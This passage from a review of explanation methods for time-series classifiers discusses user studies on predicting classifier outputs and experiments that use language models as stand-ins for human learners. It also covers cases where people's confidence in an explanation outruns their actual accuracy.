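Håvardstun and colleagues suggest several explanations. Non-experts may be unable to use counterfactuals and editing meaningfully. They may also have had too little time with them, since all three groups spent about 16 minutes on the whole task, although the third had far more to explore. Some participants may instead have started with a rule of thumb that works for 80% of real series, found exceptions while editing, dropped the rule and done worse without it.

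That last possibility seems plausible because editing can produce series unlike any in the dataset, while all the test series were real. A participant could correctly learn how the network responds to such unusual series and still do no better on the test.

On the Chinatown dataset, participants most often mentioned the rule that a sharp dip at the start means one particular class. Telle and colleagues had turned the same pattern into a rule that agreed with their network on 94.5% of series. Participants averaged 79%, so either many of them missed the pattern or they had trouble judging when a dip was sharp enough.

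Even 79% is less impressive than it looks, because always choosing the larger class would score about 71% on Chinatown, which has 259 series in one class and 104 in the other. (The published table lists these counts under ItalyPowerDemand, but it appears to have swapped the two datasets' sizes.) Participants saw three examples of each class, so they couldn't have known the proportions, but reporting kappa would have made the result easier to interpret.

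The car-charging network classified only 57% of days correctly as weekdays or weekends, fewer than it would have by always choosing the larger class. Common sense about when people charge their cars was therefore little help in predicting its output.

### Language models in place of people

Testing explanations on a language model costs less than recruiting participants, and a researcher can repeat the test at every level of detail. But the results are informative about people only if the explanations that help the model predict the classifier also help people predict it.

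Martí-Pérez and colleagues compared two ways of teaching GPT-5.1 to predict MiniRocket, a time series classifier. In one, it saw three typical series from each class and classified new ones directly. In the other, it first wrote a few rules for each class from those examples, then applied them in a separate prompt. The table also includes results for people, which come from a separate experiment in the November 2025 revision.

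| Learner and material | Chinatown | UMD | ECG200 | SonyAIBORobotSurface1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, examples | 66% | 96% | 72% | 72% |
| GPT-5.1, examples | 70% | 38% | 70% | 58% |
| GPT-5.1, written rules | 97% | 92% | 67% | 57% |

UMD was the easiest dataset for people, who could use its examples almost perfectly. It was the hardest for GPT-5.1 working directly from examples, with 38% accuracy, which is close to guessing among three classes. Screening explanations with GPT-5.1 this way would therefore have rejected examples that work well for people. Writing rules first raised GPT-5.1's accuracy to 92%, so the examples contained the necessary information, but it had not extracted that information without this step.

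Adding examples also makes an explanation more complex, and it had mixed effects. With one, three and five examples per class, the accuracy of the written rules was 69%, 92% and 92% on UMD, but 60%, 57% and 47% on SonyAIBORobotSurface1. On Chinatown, accuracy was 91%, 97% and 93%. ECG200 was the only dataset where the differences were small compared with the variation between runs.

#### Teaching gpt-5-nano about car charging

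Røkholt used a smaller model, gpt-5-nano, to compare ways of presenting charging sessions that a classifier had labelled normal or abnormal. Each trial began with a fresh conversation and an exam of 30 sessions. The model then received labelled examples and took a second exam on 30 different sessions. There were six conditions:

| Group | Pictures used for teaching | Order |
|---|---|---|
| A | Original curve with the simplification drawn over it | Planned |
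| B | Original curve with the simplification drawn over it | Random |
| C | Original curve only | Random |
| D | Simplified curve only | Planned |
| E | Simplified curve only, with a rule to keep or revise after each example | Planned |
| F | No teaching | None |

The planned order alternated between normal and abnormal sessions, starting with the normal sessions that had the fewest segments and the abnormal ones that had the most. Groups A to D had to write down their current understanding after every tenth example. The model's parameters do not change during a conversation, so it can learn only from the text and pictures in that conversation, and earlier pictures can lose influence as the conversation grows.

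Røkholt tested whether accuracy improved more in each taught group than in group F, and concluded that both the type of picture and the order of the examples affected performance after teaching. Røkholt warns that a model with fixed parameters is a limited substitute for a human learner, and treats the experiment as a step before testing people.

Some comparisons between the groups are easier to interpret than others. Groups A and B differ only in the order of the examples, and groups D and E differ mainly in how often the model revised its rule. Groups C and D differ in both picture and order, so a difference in their results would not show whether simplification helped.

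Part of any improvement by groups A and B could also come from easier exam pictures. All groups saw original curves in the first exam, but these two groups saw the simplification drawn over the curve in the second. The normal sessions printed in the thesis all have fewer segments than the abnormal ones. If that pattern holds more widely, the model could do well on an exam that shows the simplification by counting segments, without learning anything that would help with an original curve.

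### Confidence and understanding

People can like an explanation and feel that they understand the classifier without predicting it any better. Martí-Pérez and colleagues tested this with 20 computer science graduate students and people with similar training. Each participant predicted MiniRocket's output for ten Chinatown series and ten ECG200 series. They saw three examples per class for both datasets, and for one of the datasets they also saw rules written by GPT-5.1. After each prediction, they rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

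The paper reports confidence for both datasets combined and for ECG200 alone. Each dataset supplied half of the answers in each condition, so the Chinatown figures can be calculated from the averages.

| Dataset | Accuracy, examples | Accuracy, examples and rules | Confidence, examples | Confidence, examples and rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinatown | 79.8% | 93.0% | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| ECG200 | 77.0% | 79.3% | 2.7 | 4.1 |

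On Chinatown, the rules raised participants' accuracy by 13 points and their confidence by about 0.6 points. On ECG200, the rules raised accuracy by only two points but raised confidence by more than twice as much as on Chinatown. Participants who had the rules were more confident on ECG200, even though they made three times as many mistakes there. Someone who asked them only how well they understood the classifier would have concluded that the rules worked better on ECG200.

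Each cell of the table covers only ten people, and the researchers regard the study as exploratory. Thirteen participants did better with rules than without, three did worse and four did equally well. For each dataset, the researchers used the best of three rule sets, chosen by how well GPT-5.1 could apply them, so a typical set would probably help less. Results from different studies are even harder to compare. With examples alone, the three groups tested on Chinatown scored 79%, 66% and 80%, a spread as large as the gain from the rules.

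The Chinatown and ECG200 rules are similar in length but differ in how easily a person can apply them. For Chinatown, a reader has to check whether the early values stay close to zero and whether there is a strong early drop. The ECG200 rules describe how fast the curve recovers after a valley and what it does later, using phrases such as "often" and "tends to". Participants complained mainly that the rules were vague in borderline cases. They rated explanations with rules as only slightly more overloaded with detail than those without.

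A word count does not measure this kind of difficulty. Among the rule sets that GPT-5.1 wrote, longer ones were not consistently more or less accurate than shorter ones. Martí-Pérez and colleagues suggest that a complexity measure for written rules should also include the number of conditions, the number of regions of the curve that the rules mention, and how vague the wording is. They cite experiments by Lage and colleagues as evidence that an explanation's complexity affects whether people can apply it, and that people do not necessarily prefer the more useful explanations.

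Participants who were more used to reading time series plots tended to predict MiniRocket's classifications better (a correlation of 0.51), while familiarity with machine learning was barely correlated with how well they did (0.09). A drawing with ten segments may therefore be simple enough for a cardiologist who often reads such plots but too complex for a programmer who doesn't.

Most participants said they preferred examples and rules together to either alone. The combination did help them on Chinatown, but on ECG200 their preference for it could lead them to trust wrong predictions, which would be dangerous in a medical decision. Researchers can check for this by comparing confidence with accuracy for each answer. If answers with a confidence rating of 5 are correct no more often than those rated 3, people's confidence doesn't indicate whether they understand the classifier.
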